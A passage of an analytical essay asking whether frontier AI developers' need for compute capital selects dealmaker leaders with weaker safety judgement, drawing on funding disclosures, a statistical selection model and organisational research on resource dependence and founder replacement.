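# How the Need for Compute Capital Selects the Leaders and Values of AI Developers

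## Why frontier AI needs so much capital, and who supplies it

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. They all depend on compute, the hardware and running time used to train models and serve them to customers, and few people can raise enough money to pay for it at this scale. This need for compute capital (money that a company raises or commits mainly to obtain compute) may affect who runs the companies. Someone can be very good at raising capital and closing deals without being good at recognising serious risks in a product, or willing to make sacrifices to reduce them. If the industry rewards dealmaking above all, dealmakers may end up in charge, and their companies' values may change too. How likely that is depends partly on what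 the money pays for and what its suppliers get in return.

### What the money buys

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable settings. To train one, engineers run large amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips. The network predicts the next piece of data, the training software measures the error and adjusts the settings to reduce it, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months. In later stages, engineers set the network tasks and reinforce whatever led to success. Because the chips have to exchange results constantly, a developer can't do the work slowly on a small machine and needs the whole cluster, with its building and power supply, at the same time. Researchers also run many smaller experiments before the main run, most of which never turn into a product.

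The other main cost is serving the finished model. Chips have to run it for every customer request, so this cost grows with use.

Anthropic spent most of its compute money in the first half of 2026 on something other than serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for those six months, and computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion. The research figure looks too high and may include other research costs. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all compute and infrastructure together came to 55 percent of the half-year's $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion. That total is more consistent with the $5.6 billion that *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives for the second quarter alone. By either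 estimate, serving customers accounted for less than a third of the spending.

Research spending comes before revenue because developers can't sell a model that doesn't exist yet. They also have to book computing capacity long before they need it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer that books too little loses customers to competitors, while one that books too much may not earn enough to pay for it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

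Anthropic owes much of its compute bill no matter how much its customers buy, and they make no matching commitment. Roughly 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reported, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. So far, growth has covered the gap. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 but 55 percent of it a year later, according to Zinner. Still, the margin is thin enough to disappear in one quarter. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, linked to capacity bought on short terms.

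Falling prices do little to reduce the capital a frontier AI company needs. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That makes it much cheaper to match last year's best model, but a company whose business depends on having this year's best model has rivals that get the same savings and can spend them on more training.

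### From one training run to twenty years of commitments

Published cost figures for AI measure quite different things, and it is easy to set them side by side as if they didn't. In date order:

- **2017–2018.** OpenAI was a nonprofit when its founders concluded in 2017 that they needed a much bigger computer and far more capital. In a 2018 email Elon Musk, then its leading donor, put the need at "billions per year immediately or forget it", as O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI*, reported from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit against the company.
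- **November 2025.** Training a single frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could soon approach $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.
- **February 2026.** OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The round later grew to about $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.
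- **November 2026.** Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, EconoTimes reported. Nine days later it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The Axios figure is for one training run, which is in effect the use of a cluster for a few months. The $900.9 billion is a set of promises to pay for chips, buildings and electricity over many years. The same capacity will support many training runs, all the experiments around them and the serving of customers, so dividing the total by the price of one run would not be useful. Only $70.7 billion of the total is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between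 2031 and 2045.

A commitment is also different from money already spent. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies build and own the buildings, and they can borrow to do so because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

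As a result, Anthropic uses investors' money less to pay past bills than to persuade suppliers and lenders that it can pay future ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and so had "spent very little money". AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gave a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Fundraising skill at a frontier developer therefore includes convincing landlords and chip makers, as much as shareholders, of the company's forecasts for the 2030s.

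### How money turns into control

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company. An investor who buys equity has no right to get the money back, but gains if the company becomes more valuable and usually has a vote. Debt is a loan. The lender has a right to repayment with interest and normally has no vote as long as the borrower pays. Some loans convert into shares, so the distinction is not always clear.

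Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Board control, the power to elect a majority of the directors, is the most direct way to decide who leads the company.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form doesn't determine who picks the directors, so a company has to arrange that separately.

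A funder with no votes may still have influence if the company will need more money from it later. This influence is harder to observe because it can work without anyone making a threat.

### The suppliers

Donors paid for OpenAI's first years. A donor gets no shares or repayment and has no formal claim on the organisation, though large donors often sit on the board. A donor's influence depends mostly on how many other donors there are. OpenAI relied heavily on Musk, which put him in a position to compete for its leadership. The other founders resisted, and Musk left the board in 2018.

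Venture funds invest other people's money in young companies in exchange for shares. They usually ask for rights that ordinary shareholders don't get: first claim on the proceeds if the company sells for a low price, a veto over certain decisions and, for the fund that leads a round, a seat on the board. They also have more practice in replacing founders than any other outside investors. But they matter less as the sums grow. William Blair, an investment bank, reports that AI deals make up nearly two-thirds of the value of all venture deals, and that ten companies took 41 percent of US venture dollars. It adds that traditional funds are turning to much younger AI companies as valuations rise and later rounds become harder to get into. Venture funds have the strongest customary rights over leadership, and their best chance to use them is early, before a developer needs tens of billions of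 dollars.

SoftBank, a financial investor, has put about $64.6 billion into OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent, IT之家 reported. In a company with one vote per share, a stake that size would be enough to get a hearing from the board but not to choose its members.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing capacity, so much of the money they invest in AI developers comes back to them as payment for it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified in the Musk case that OpenAI wanted help with "very capital-intensive projects like building giant data centers". Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. Amazon's investment in OpenAI also came with a commercial partnership. Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud companies are much larger than their investments in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports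 that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver.

These companies don't necessarily get a vote. Anthropic's Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carry almost no voting rights and generally turn into voting stock only when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. But the cloud companies are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors all at once, and Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A chief executive who has to go back to them for more capacity has good reason to keep their confidence. If compute capital does select leaders at a company with this structure, it probably does so more through that dependence than through shareholder votes.

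Chip makers also invest in or lend to the developers that buy their products. OpenAI announced Nvidia's $30 billion investment together with an arrangement for Nvidia's next generation of hardware, and Forlini lists Broadcom, another chip company, as the source of up to $42 billion in potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure. The chip maker gets sales and perhaps a customer whose systems suit its chips. It has influence because it decides who receives scarce hardware first. Nvidia and SoftBank both paid OpenAI in instalments, finishing around the start of October 2026. Paying in instalments can give an investor more influence if the contract allows it to stop before it has paid in full.

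Sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of states. William Blair describes them as patient investors that are less concerned about short-term swings in value and pursue national as well as financial aims, since many governments now see AI as a matter of infrastructure and security. These funds usually receive minority stakes. The US government can review foreign investments that bring a board seat or access to sensitive technology, which gives both the fund and the company a reason to keep the stake passive. A sovereign wealth fund would be unlikely to choose a chief executive, but it could well care where the company builds its data centres.

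Lenders include banks, bondholders and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. They receive interest, often a claim on the borrower's assets, and covenants, which are the borrower's promises to limit certain actions, such as taking on more debt. A lender has little say over management unless the borrower breaks a covenant or misses a payment, when it may gain a great deal. In AI, much of the lending goes to data centre owners, and the developer's only connection to it is the rent it pays them. William Blair notes that investors in this infrastructure are not betting on any particular model. They need the developer to stay solvent, but presumably care little about its views on safety.

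Public shareholders buy stock on an exchange. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also sells compute to Anthropic, raised $75 billion from them in June 2026, a record until Anthropic's sale in November. These investors can sell their shares at any time, and they get regular disclosure of the company's accounts and, ordinarily, one vote per share. Acting together, they can replace a board, and large asset managers sometimes do. Founders can prevent this by keeping special shares. Anthropic's public investors have one vote per share, but a company the founders own has 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust generally elects the majority of the board. The public investors can therefore put pressure on Anthropic only by selling their shares, which would lower the share price and make the next round of capital more expensive.

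The last source is a parent company's profits. Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for AI with cash from their other businesses, whereas OpenAI may have to borrow, as Axios noted. The head of a laboratory funded this way needs the approval of the parent company rather than of outside investors. The parent has more control than a venture fund could negotiate, because it owns the laboratory outright, sets its budget and can replace its head without asking anyone. The head still has to compete for capital with the company's other divisions, and one chief executive decides who gets it.

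## The argument in four premises

The claim that the need for compute capital puts the wrong people in charge of AI rests on four premises:

1. A company can't reach the frontier of AI without capital from outsiders.
2. Because of that need, the people who can raise the capital become the company's leaders and stay in charge.
3. The qualities that win capital are unrelated to safety judgement, or opposed to it.
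4. A leader's safety judgement affects how safely the company acts.

Safety judgement means recognising serious risks and being willing to make sacrifices to reduce them, so a leader who sees a danger clearly and releases the product anyway lacks it. If all four premises are true, frontier developers act less safely than they would if safety judgement counted for more in choosing their leaders. The argument holds even if nobody acts in bad faith and the leaders are about as careful as most people, as long as the companies passed over someone more careful.

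### If a premise is false

OpenAI and Anthropic need outside capital. Google and Meta can fund themselves from their profits, so the first premise doesn't hold for them, though competing for an internal budget may have a similar effect. The need for outside capital may also fade. Anthropic's compute costs have already fallen sharply relative to its revenue, and a developer that could fund itself would have less reason to please investors. By then, though, the people who raised the money might be well established in their jobs.

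The step from needing capital to choosing a leader is less obvious. It draws on resource dependence, the theory that whoever secures an organisation's scarcest resource gains power inside it. But a company can hire a finance chief who is good at raising money and keep someone else as leader, and founders with special voting shares can stay even if they are bad at raising money. If frontier developers work like that, the need for capital doesn't decide who leads. It could still change what the leaders do, because even a founder who can't be dismissed may need more funding.

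If the qualities that win capital instead tend to come with good safety judgement, the argument reverses, and the need for capital improves the leadership. This is plausible, since a lender who depends on twenty years of rent has a reason to prefer developers that avoid disasters. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* suggests the opposite. It describes the people most alert to catastrophic risk as sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, and argues that this style doesn't win over venture capitalists. Kidd, who founded an AI safety organisation, also calls the post "a lot of hot takes". One reader objected that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, and these founders have raised a great deal of money.

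A leader's judgement may also make little difference to what a company does. Brookings' *Researchers United?* questions the assumption that the power to shape AI's effects lies overwhelmingly with the people at the top, and recommends paying more attention to the researchers who build the systems. If staff, the law or competition determine how carefully a company tests its models, replacing the chief executive would change little.

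### How much the correlation matters

It matters a lot whether better fundraisers tend to have worse safety judgement or the two traits are merely unrelated. Suppose a company is choosing a leader from 100 candidates, each with one score for fundraising skill and another for safety judgement. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people score between −1 and 1. The company picks the best fundraiser and ignores safety judgement.

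The best of 100 will be far above average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected top score among *n* people:

(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

For 100 people, ln(ln *n*) is about 1.527, the bracket comes to about 1.258, and its fourth power is about 2.5.

The correlation ρ measures how closely the two scores move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the scores are jointly normal, someone with a fundraising score of *F* has an expected safety score of ρ × *F*. The best fundraiser's expected safety score is therefore 2.5 × ρ.

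| Correlation between the traits | Expected safety judgement of the best fundraiser | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 31st |
| 0 | 0 | 50th |
| +0.3 | +0.75 | 77th |

At zero correlation, choosing the best fundraiser does no harm compared with choosing someone at random, but it passes up a better choice. A company that gave the two traits equal weight could expect its pick to score about 1.8 on both. (With independent traits, the sum of the two scores divided by √2 is also standard normal, so the best of 100 scores about 2.5 on that combined measure, and 2.5/√2 is about 1.8.) The company would lose 0.7 of a standard deviation in fundraising skill and gain 1.8 in safety judgement. Whether it could make that trade depends on how strong the competition for capital is. If a slightly weaker fundraiser means losing the cluster to a rival, the company doesn't really have that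 option.

The size of the pool has a limited effect. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the top fundraising score rises only to about 3.9, and a correlation of −0.2 then gives an expected safety score of about −0.8. Individual results also vary widely around these averages. With 100 candidates, about three in ten winners would still have above-average safety judgement at a correlation of −0.2, and about two in ten would fall below average at +0.3. Too few people run frontier developers for anyone to work out the correlation from them.

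The effect on a company's conduct would probably be smaller than the effect on its leader. If, for illustration, one standard deviation more safety judgement in a leader improved the company's conduct by 0.2 standard deviations, a leader 0.5 standard deviations below the mean would lower it by only 0.1. That could still matter if the possible accident is bad enough, but it would be hard to detect.

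### A trade-off that selection creates

Among well-known people in AI, good fundraisers may seem to tend to be careless about safety, and careful people may seem unable to raise money. Even if this pattern is real, it may not be evidence that the two traits conflict.

In a hypothetical group of 400 people, each person has high or low fundraising skill and high or low safety judgement. Half the group is high in each trait and the traits are independent, so there are 100 people in each of the four combinations. If a person must be high in at least one trait to become prominent in AI, whether by raising money or by being known for work on risk, then 300 people can become prominent and the 100 who are low in both cannot.

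| | High safety judgement | Low safety judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong fundraisers** | 100 admitted | 100 admitted |
| **Weak fundraisers** | 100 admitted | 100 left out |

Half of the 200 strong fundraisers who got in have high safety judgement, compared with all of the 100 weak fundraisers, who could not have got in without it. The correlation between the two traits is zero among all 400 people and −0.5 among the 300 who got in. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients.

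Half of the strong fundraisers in this example have high safety judgement, the same share as in the whole population. They look worse only in comparison with colleagues who needed high safety judgement to enter the field. So if a survey of prominent AI figures found a negative correlation between fundraising ability and safety judgement, it wouldn't establish that the qualities that win capital work against safety judgement. To show that, it would have to include people who tried to enter the field and failed, or measure the traits before anyone became prominent.

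The trade-off is partly real, however. If a board can choose only from the 300, on average it does better on safety by picking a weak fundraiser. But 100 of the 300 have both traits, so a board that could identify them wouldn't have to give up either. In practice, fundraising skill is much easier to check than safety judgement, because completed funding rounds are public and avoided accidents usually aren't.

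### Selection, adaptation and people who stay away

Even if the leaders of frontier developers turned out to have poor safety judgement, the need for capital might not have selected them for it. At least four processes could produce that result, and each would leave different evidence.

| Process | How it works | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of leaders | Investors or boards choose and keep people who raise capital well | The people who won the job had weaker safety judgement than their rivals before they raised any money |
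| Selection of companies | Companies that spend more on safety lose customers or funding | Careful companies shrink or fail, whoever runs them |
| Adaptation | Pressure or incentives change leaders who are already in place | The same person acts differently once the need for capital grows |
| Self-selection | People with strong safety judgement don't want the job | Careful candidates are missing before any investor or board has chosen |

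In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed selection among organisations as an alternative to the dominant view that organisations adapt to their surroundings. They argued that strong inertial pressures make an organisation's structure hard to change. If this is true of companies, an industry changes mainly because some companies disappear and others take their place.

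Few companies develop frontier AI, and they have changed their legal structure, products and policies within a few years. Inertia is therefore a weaker assumption for them than it would be for railways, for example. Selection among companies may still have happened early, before outsiders were paying attention, because some teams never found the money to build a large model.

Self-selection could favor people who worry more about AI or people who worry less. Someone who thinks advanced AI may be catastrophic might refuse to build it, which would leave the field to people who worry less. But the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started their companies partly because they feared that somebody else would build it first and use it badly. This suggests that concern about AI drew some people into the field, although it may have drawn in those most confident that they could be trusted with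 the technology.

These differences affect which remedies might work. Replacing a chief executive might help if investors had picked the wrong person, but it would do little against adaptation, because the successor would face the same pressure.

### What leaders thought before and after raising money

The most direct test would compare what leaders believe with what they do, but their beliefs can't be measured reliably. In political science, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) asked in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* whether voters make politicians adopt more moderate positions (adaptation) or simply choose between politicians whose positions are already fixed (selection). Comparing the policies politicians prefer with how they vote in office would answer the question, but no reliable measure of those preferences exists either.

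Lee and colleagues got around this by studying very close elections to the US House of Representatives. When a party wins a seat by a tiny margin, chance largely decides which party holds it, and the holder has an advantage at the next election. The researchers could therefore compare otherwise similar districts that differed in which party had the advantage. They divided the difference in later voting records into two parts. They calculated the part due to selection by multiplying the increase in a Democrat's chance of winning the next election by the usual gap between Democratic and Republican voting records. The rest would come from politicians changing their positions as they became safer or more vulnerable. In data from 1946 to 1995, they found no such change, meaning that voters chose between fixed positions.

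An equivalent study of AI would compare companies that narrowly secured a large funding round with similar companies that narrowly missed one. There are far too few frontier developers for that. The finding about Congress also may not apply to AI companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that voters don't change politicians' positions because a candidate can't credibly promise to be moderate once in office. Investors can enforce promises better because they can write conditions into a contract, pay in instalments or refuse to join the next round. Companies therefore seem more likely to adapt to their investors than politicians are to adapt to voters.

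The remaining evidence is what leaders have said publicly over time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has one of the longest records. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* (April 2026). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) collects later statements. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to adopt federal licensing and external audits. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would be "impressive but manageable". The institute, a campaign group that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, concluded that Altman had tempered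 his warnings.

This sequence fits adaptation better than selection of leaders, because the same man issued the early warnings and later raised the money. It doesn't establish that the money changed his mind. He may have learned from a decade of working with the technology, or thought a reassuring tone was more useful once governments were listening. His 2026 call to "de-escalate the rhetoric" followed a week of violence, and Platformer noted that the same post still described AI in existential terms. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them.

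Other leaders don't show the same pattern. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and still put the chance of it going bad at 10 to 20 percent in 2024, while building his own AI company. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta can pay for compute with its own cash, has called AI deception one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". Demis Hassabis, whose company Google DeepMind also has a rich parent, calls it "incredibly dangerous". If the need for outside capital were the main influence on what leaders say about risk, Zuckerberg and Hassabis should sound more alike than they do.

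*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) makes a more systematic comparison. It scores 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 by seven AI executives and investors, two texts each. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a technological utopia or acknowledging a risk. Each text's score was the weighted rate of sentences expressing or defending excessive trust in technology, minus the rate of sentences that went against it. Most of the seven moved towards techno-optimism over time, but Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI was the exception.

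A general change of mood after the launch of ChatGPT would explain this shift at least as well as adaptation to the need for capital. The seven include Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, who supply capital, and Sundar Pichai, whose company, Google, has plenty. The scores also depend on the choice of texts. Dario Amodei's earlier text consists of remarks on Anthropic's policy for managing risks, while the later one, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is an essay about the good AI could do. Their scores would differ even if his views had stayed the same. Pérez-Urbina warns against treating the scores as objective measures of anyone's beliefs.

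Better evidence would have to come from private emails, board minutes and drafts of safety policies, written before and after a funding round by people who didn't expect them to be published. Lawsuits sometimes make such records public. For self-selection, it would help to know who turned down senior jobs at frontier developers, and why.

### Judging leaders by what they give up

Public statements are a poor guide to safety judgement because they are so easy to make. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

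Some writers on AI safety therefore propose asking less about what leaders ultimately want and more about how they trade power against other values. On this view, most leaders of AI companies probably want a good future for humanity, and their final aims would matter mainly if one of them defeated all the competition. Until then, leaders will keep getting chances to gain power or resources by giving up some safety or sharing less of the benefits, so the important question is how often they decline.

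Good safety research is useful, but if it also improves a company's products or reputation, the company's leader hasn't had to choose between safety and the company's interests. A leader's priorities are clearer when safety requires giving up money, time or position, such as by delaying a profitable model or supporting a law that would bind the leader's own company.

Good safety judgement takes more than a willingness to give up power. A leader also has to notice the danger, which depends on changing one's mind when the evidence changes and resisting convenient conclusions. The proposal's proponents accept this. A harder problem is that a leader may sincerely believe that gaining power is the safe choice, because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. Outsiders can see that the leader took the power but can't easily tell whether the reason was good.

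Altman may have shown restraint in September 2026, when he confirmed that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. He said a sale would come at an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety (Fortune, 2026). Putting off a source of capital is the kind of sacrifice relevant to the proposal. But OpenAI had already raised a very large private round that year, so it may have given up little by waiting, and companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

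Pledges to pause are a more demanding test, since a company that stops development alone could lose its place at the frontier. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached dangerous limits. Some made pausing conditional on what competitors do. The usual argument for such conditions is that stopping alone would only let a competitor take the lead.

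Two of these companies depend on outside investors and two belong to businesses with large profits, so the need for outside capital can't be the whole explanation. Competition affects all four. The chief executives who weakened the pledges were generally the ones in charge when their companies made them, so the retreat didn't require new leaders. Those leaders may have adapted, or they may never have been willing to pause and hadn't yet had to show it.

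## Does control of scarce money decide who leads?

The second premise is that the need for capital puts fundraisers in charge and keeps them there. Researchers have studied similar questions in hospitals, large manufacturers and thousands of start-ups. Their evidence suggests that people who supply scarce money often gain a say in who leads. The person who raised the money doesn't necessarily benefit, and in start-ups is often replaced as leader.

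### How dependence becomes power

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) is the main account of resource dependence. It starts from the fact that organisations can't supply everything they need themselves. Suppose a theatre has always lived on ticket sales, but its audience shrinks and it comes to need large gifts from two wealthy donors. The donors can now ask for something in return, such as seats on the board. The manager who knows the donors and keeps them happy becomes hard to do without, so colleagues start giving way to that manager on other matters, perhaps including which plays to put on. When the theatre's director retires, the board looks for someone "capable of coping with the critical problems facing the organization", as Pfeffer and Salancik put it. By then most people at the theatre think the critical problem is donations, so the manager is an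 obvious candidate.

The donors' power depends on how badly the theatre needs the money and how easily it could find other donors.

Hambrick tested the middle step, from solving a problem to gaining influence, in *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981). Executives had more power if they dealt with the main demand of their industry's environment, through the department they ran or the outside developments they followed. The company's strategy also affected who had power. Different kinds of executives could therefore gain influence at two AI developers with the same need for chips.

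Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, saw this process as mostly healthy because it gives influence to people who can deal with an organisation's real problems. They worried more about formal authority and centralised control, which can shield an organisation from changes in its surroundings. But they judged the process by whether the organisation copes with the demands on it, and a company can cope very well while putting other people at risk.

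The theory also leaves open a question that matters a great deal for the second premise. In the theatre, the donors gain power and so does the manager who deals with them, but the donors may decide that someone else would make better use of their gifts. They can then use their board seats to get rid of the manager. Resource dependence explains why both have influence, without predicting that the fundraiser will win if they disagree. (In the early contest to lead OpenAI, the largest donor was the one who left.)

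### Hospitals and large manufacturers

In 1977 Pfeffer and Salancik published a study of the chief administrators of 57 hospitals. They compared each hospital's circumstances, including where its money came from, with the administrator's background and time in the job. Administrators' backgrounds varied with the source of funding, as the theory predicts.

This is a correlation in a small sample, and the influence could run the other way. An administrator with a business background might seek the kinds of funding that such people know how to get, and so shape which funding the hospital depends on. Even if funding did determine who got the job, the study examined what kind of person ran a hospital and didn't test whether the people who brought in the money rose to the top.

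Dependence can also change what an organisation does without changing its leader. Pfeffer and Salancik's book describes a study in which Israeli managers said how much return they would give up to invest in an area that the government wanted to develop. Managers whose companies sold more to the government were willing to give up more. American defence contractors that depended more on the government gave more positive replies to women looking for work, at a time when the government wanted contractors to hire more women. Both findings are about what companies told people, which may differ from what they did. Dependence on investors could likewise make an AI company more or less careful, according to what the investors want.

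The best-known evidence that control of money leads to the top job comes from large American corporations. The sociologist Neil Fligstein examined the careers of the presidents of the 100 largest companies in each decade from 1919 to 1979. In the early decades, many had founded their companies or come up through manufacturing. People from sales and marketing became more common towards the middle of the century, followed by people from finance.

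Fligstein (1987) considered several explanations, which he treated as parts of one struggle for power inside the company:

- **Strategy.** Companies moved into unrelated lines of business. An expert in making steel has no special ability to judge a chain of hotels, but a finance executive can compare the two by their rate of return.
- **Structure.** Companies reorganised into separate divisions, and head office decided how much money each one received.
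- **Law.** Stricter antitrust rules after 1950 made it harder to buy a competitor or a supplier, which encouraged companies to buy unrelated businesses.
- **Imitation.** Companies copied others in their industry that had already put finance executives in charge.

According to Görgens's *Determinants and consequences of CEO selection* (2011), Fligstein concluded that a company's strategy, structure and outside environment determine which background it wants in its chief executive.

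None of these explanations requires a shortage of outside capital. In the decades after the Second World War, large American companies paid for most of their investment from their own profits. Their finance executives gained power mainly by deciding how to divide money the company already had. Their position was closer to that of whoever sets the AI budget at Google or Meta than to that of a founder asking investors for $10 billion. Imitation is also a problem for the simplest version of resource dependence, because a company that copies others may choose a finance executive whether or not it needs one.

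The advantage of a finance background didn't last. Ocasio and Kim (1999), in *The circulation of corporate control*, studied 275 new chief executives appointed by large US manufacturers between 1981 and 1992. They treated each appointment as both a contest for the job and an argument about what the company should do. A group long in power becomes identified with a strategy, so when that strategy loses its appeal, rivals from other departments have a chance to replace the group. Ocasio and Kim found that finance executives had become politically "obsolete" in this way, and that the business conditions that once favoured them had also changed. Ideas about how to run a company varied between industries and remained open to challenge, and Ocasio and Kim concluded that these ideas were more like styles than fixed institutions.

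In the 1980s, hostile takeovers and heavy corporate borrowing gave American managers more reason than before to worry about what investors thought. Investors seem to have gained influence over companies while people with finance backgrounds were becoming less common as chief executives. This timing fits poorly with the idea that powerful capital markets put finance people in charge.

A finance background is also a poor measure of fundraising skill. Someone can spend a career in accounting without ever raising money from investors, and Dario Amodei, who has raised enormous sums for Anthropic, was previously a researcher. The studies of manufacturers are therefore good evidence that companies change their views on what kind of leader they need, but weak evidence about dealmakers.

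A company can get financial expertise from its board as well as by hiring a finance chief. Görgens argues that a company with financial problems has more reason to appoint a finance specialist as chief executive if its independent directors lack financial expertise.

### Founders who raise the money and lose the job

Start-ups are a closer comparison because they need outside capital to grow, and their investors usually negotiate for control in return. Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri (2002) studied about 170 young companies in California. Those with venture capital were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive and did so sooner. Hellmann and Puri counted anyone who hadn't founded the company as an outsider, including people who already worked there. Some of the replaced founders appeared to go willingly and others didn't.

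In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Noam Wasserman followed 202 internet companies to see when founders stopped being chief executive, and found that success could make their position less secure. Founders became much more likely to leave the post after the company finished developing its product, and more likely with each round of outside financing. They usually celebrate both events with a party, Wasserman says in a recorded talk, STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024). Once the product is finished, the chief executive's job is different, because the company needs to sell the product and build new departments. Raising money changes who can decide that the founder isn't suited to that job.

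One example is Wily Technology, a software company that Lew Cirne, an engineer, founded in 1997. He raised two large rounds of venture capital within about two years, which gave the investors three of the five board seats. When the company needed its next round, the board wanted someone with stronger business skills and replaced Cirne with Richard Williams, a professional manager. Wily later sold for $375 million, and Cirne said he could never have achieved that himself. At his next company, he used his own money for as long as he could and made sure to keep control of the board. The founder of a frontier AI developer can't do the same, because nobody can pay for a large computing cluster out of savings.

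Wasserman told Voyles in an interview that by the third round of financing, 52 percent of the founders in his data who had been chief executive no longer were, and nearly three-quarters of those had not stepped down voluntarily. Boards had therefore pushed out almost four in ten of these founders, who had succeeded in raising money more than once.

*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) measured how much company value founders give up by keeping control. It used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups from 2005 to 2012. Each start-up scored one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point was associated with a valuation 17 to 22 percent lower. If the two reductions compound, a start-up with both kinds of control would be worth roughly 31 to 39 percent less than a similar one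 with neither. The gap was larger among companies at least three years old.

Wasserman calls this a choice between the throne and the kingdom, in which founders can keep control of a smaller company or own part of a larger one. But investors may also avoid weak companies, which would leave the founders of those companies in charge. Wasserman partly dealt with this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of changes, such as a product starting to fail. He also says his tests don't assume that the influence runs in only one direction.

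### Do investors choose leaders or choose companies?

Companies with venture capital replace their founders more often, but the cause may not be the investors. They may look for companies with good technology and a founder who was going to step aside anyway. Conti and Graham tried to separate these possibilities in *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup CEO Replacement and Performance*, using a sample of 3,695 American start-ups. They recorded who ran each company in October 2008 and again in April 2015, by which time about 30 percent had a new chief executive.

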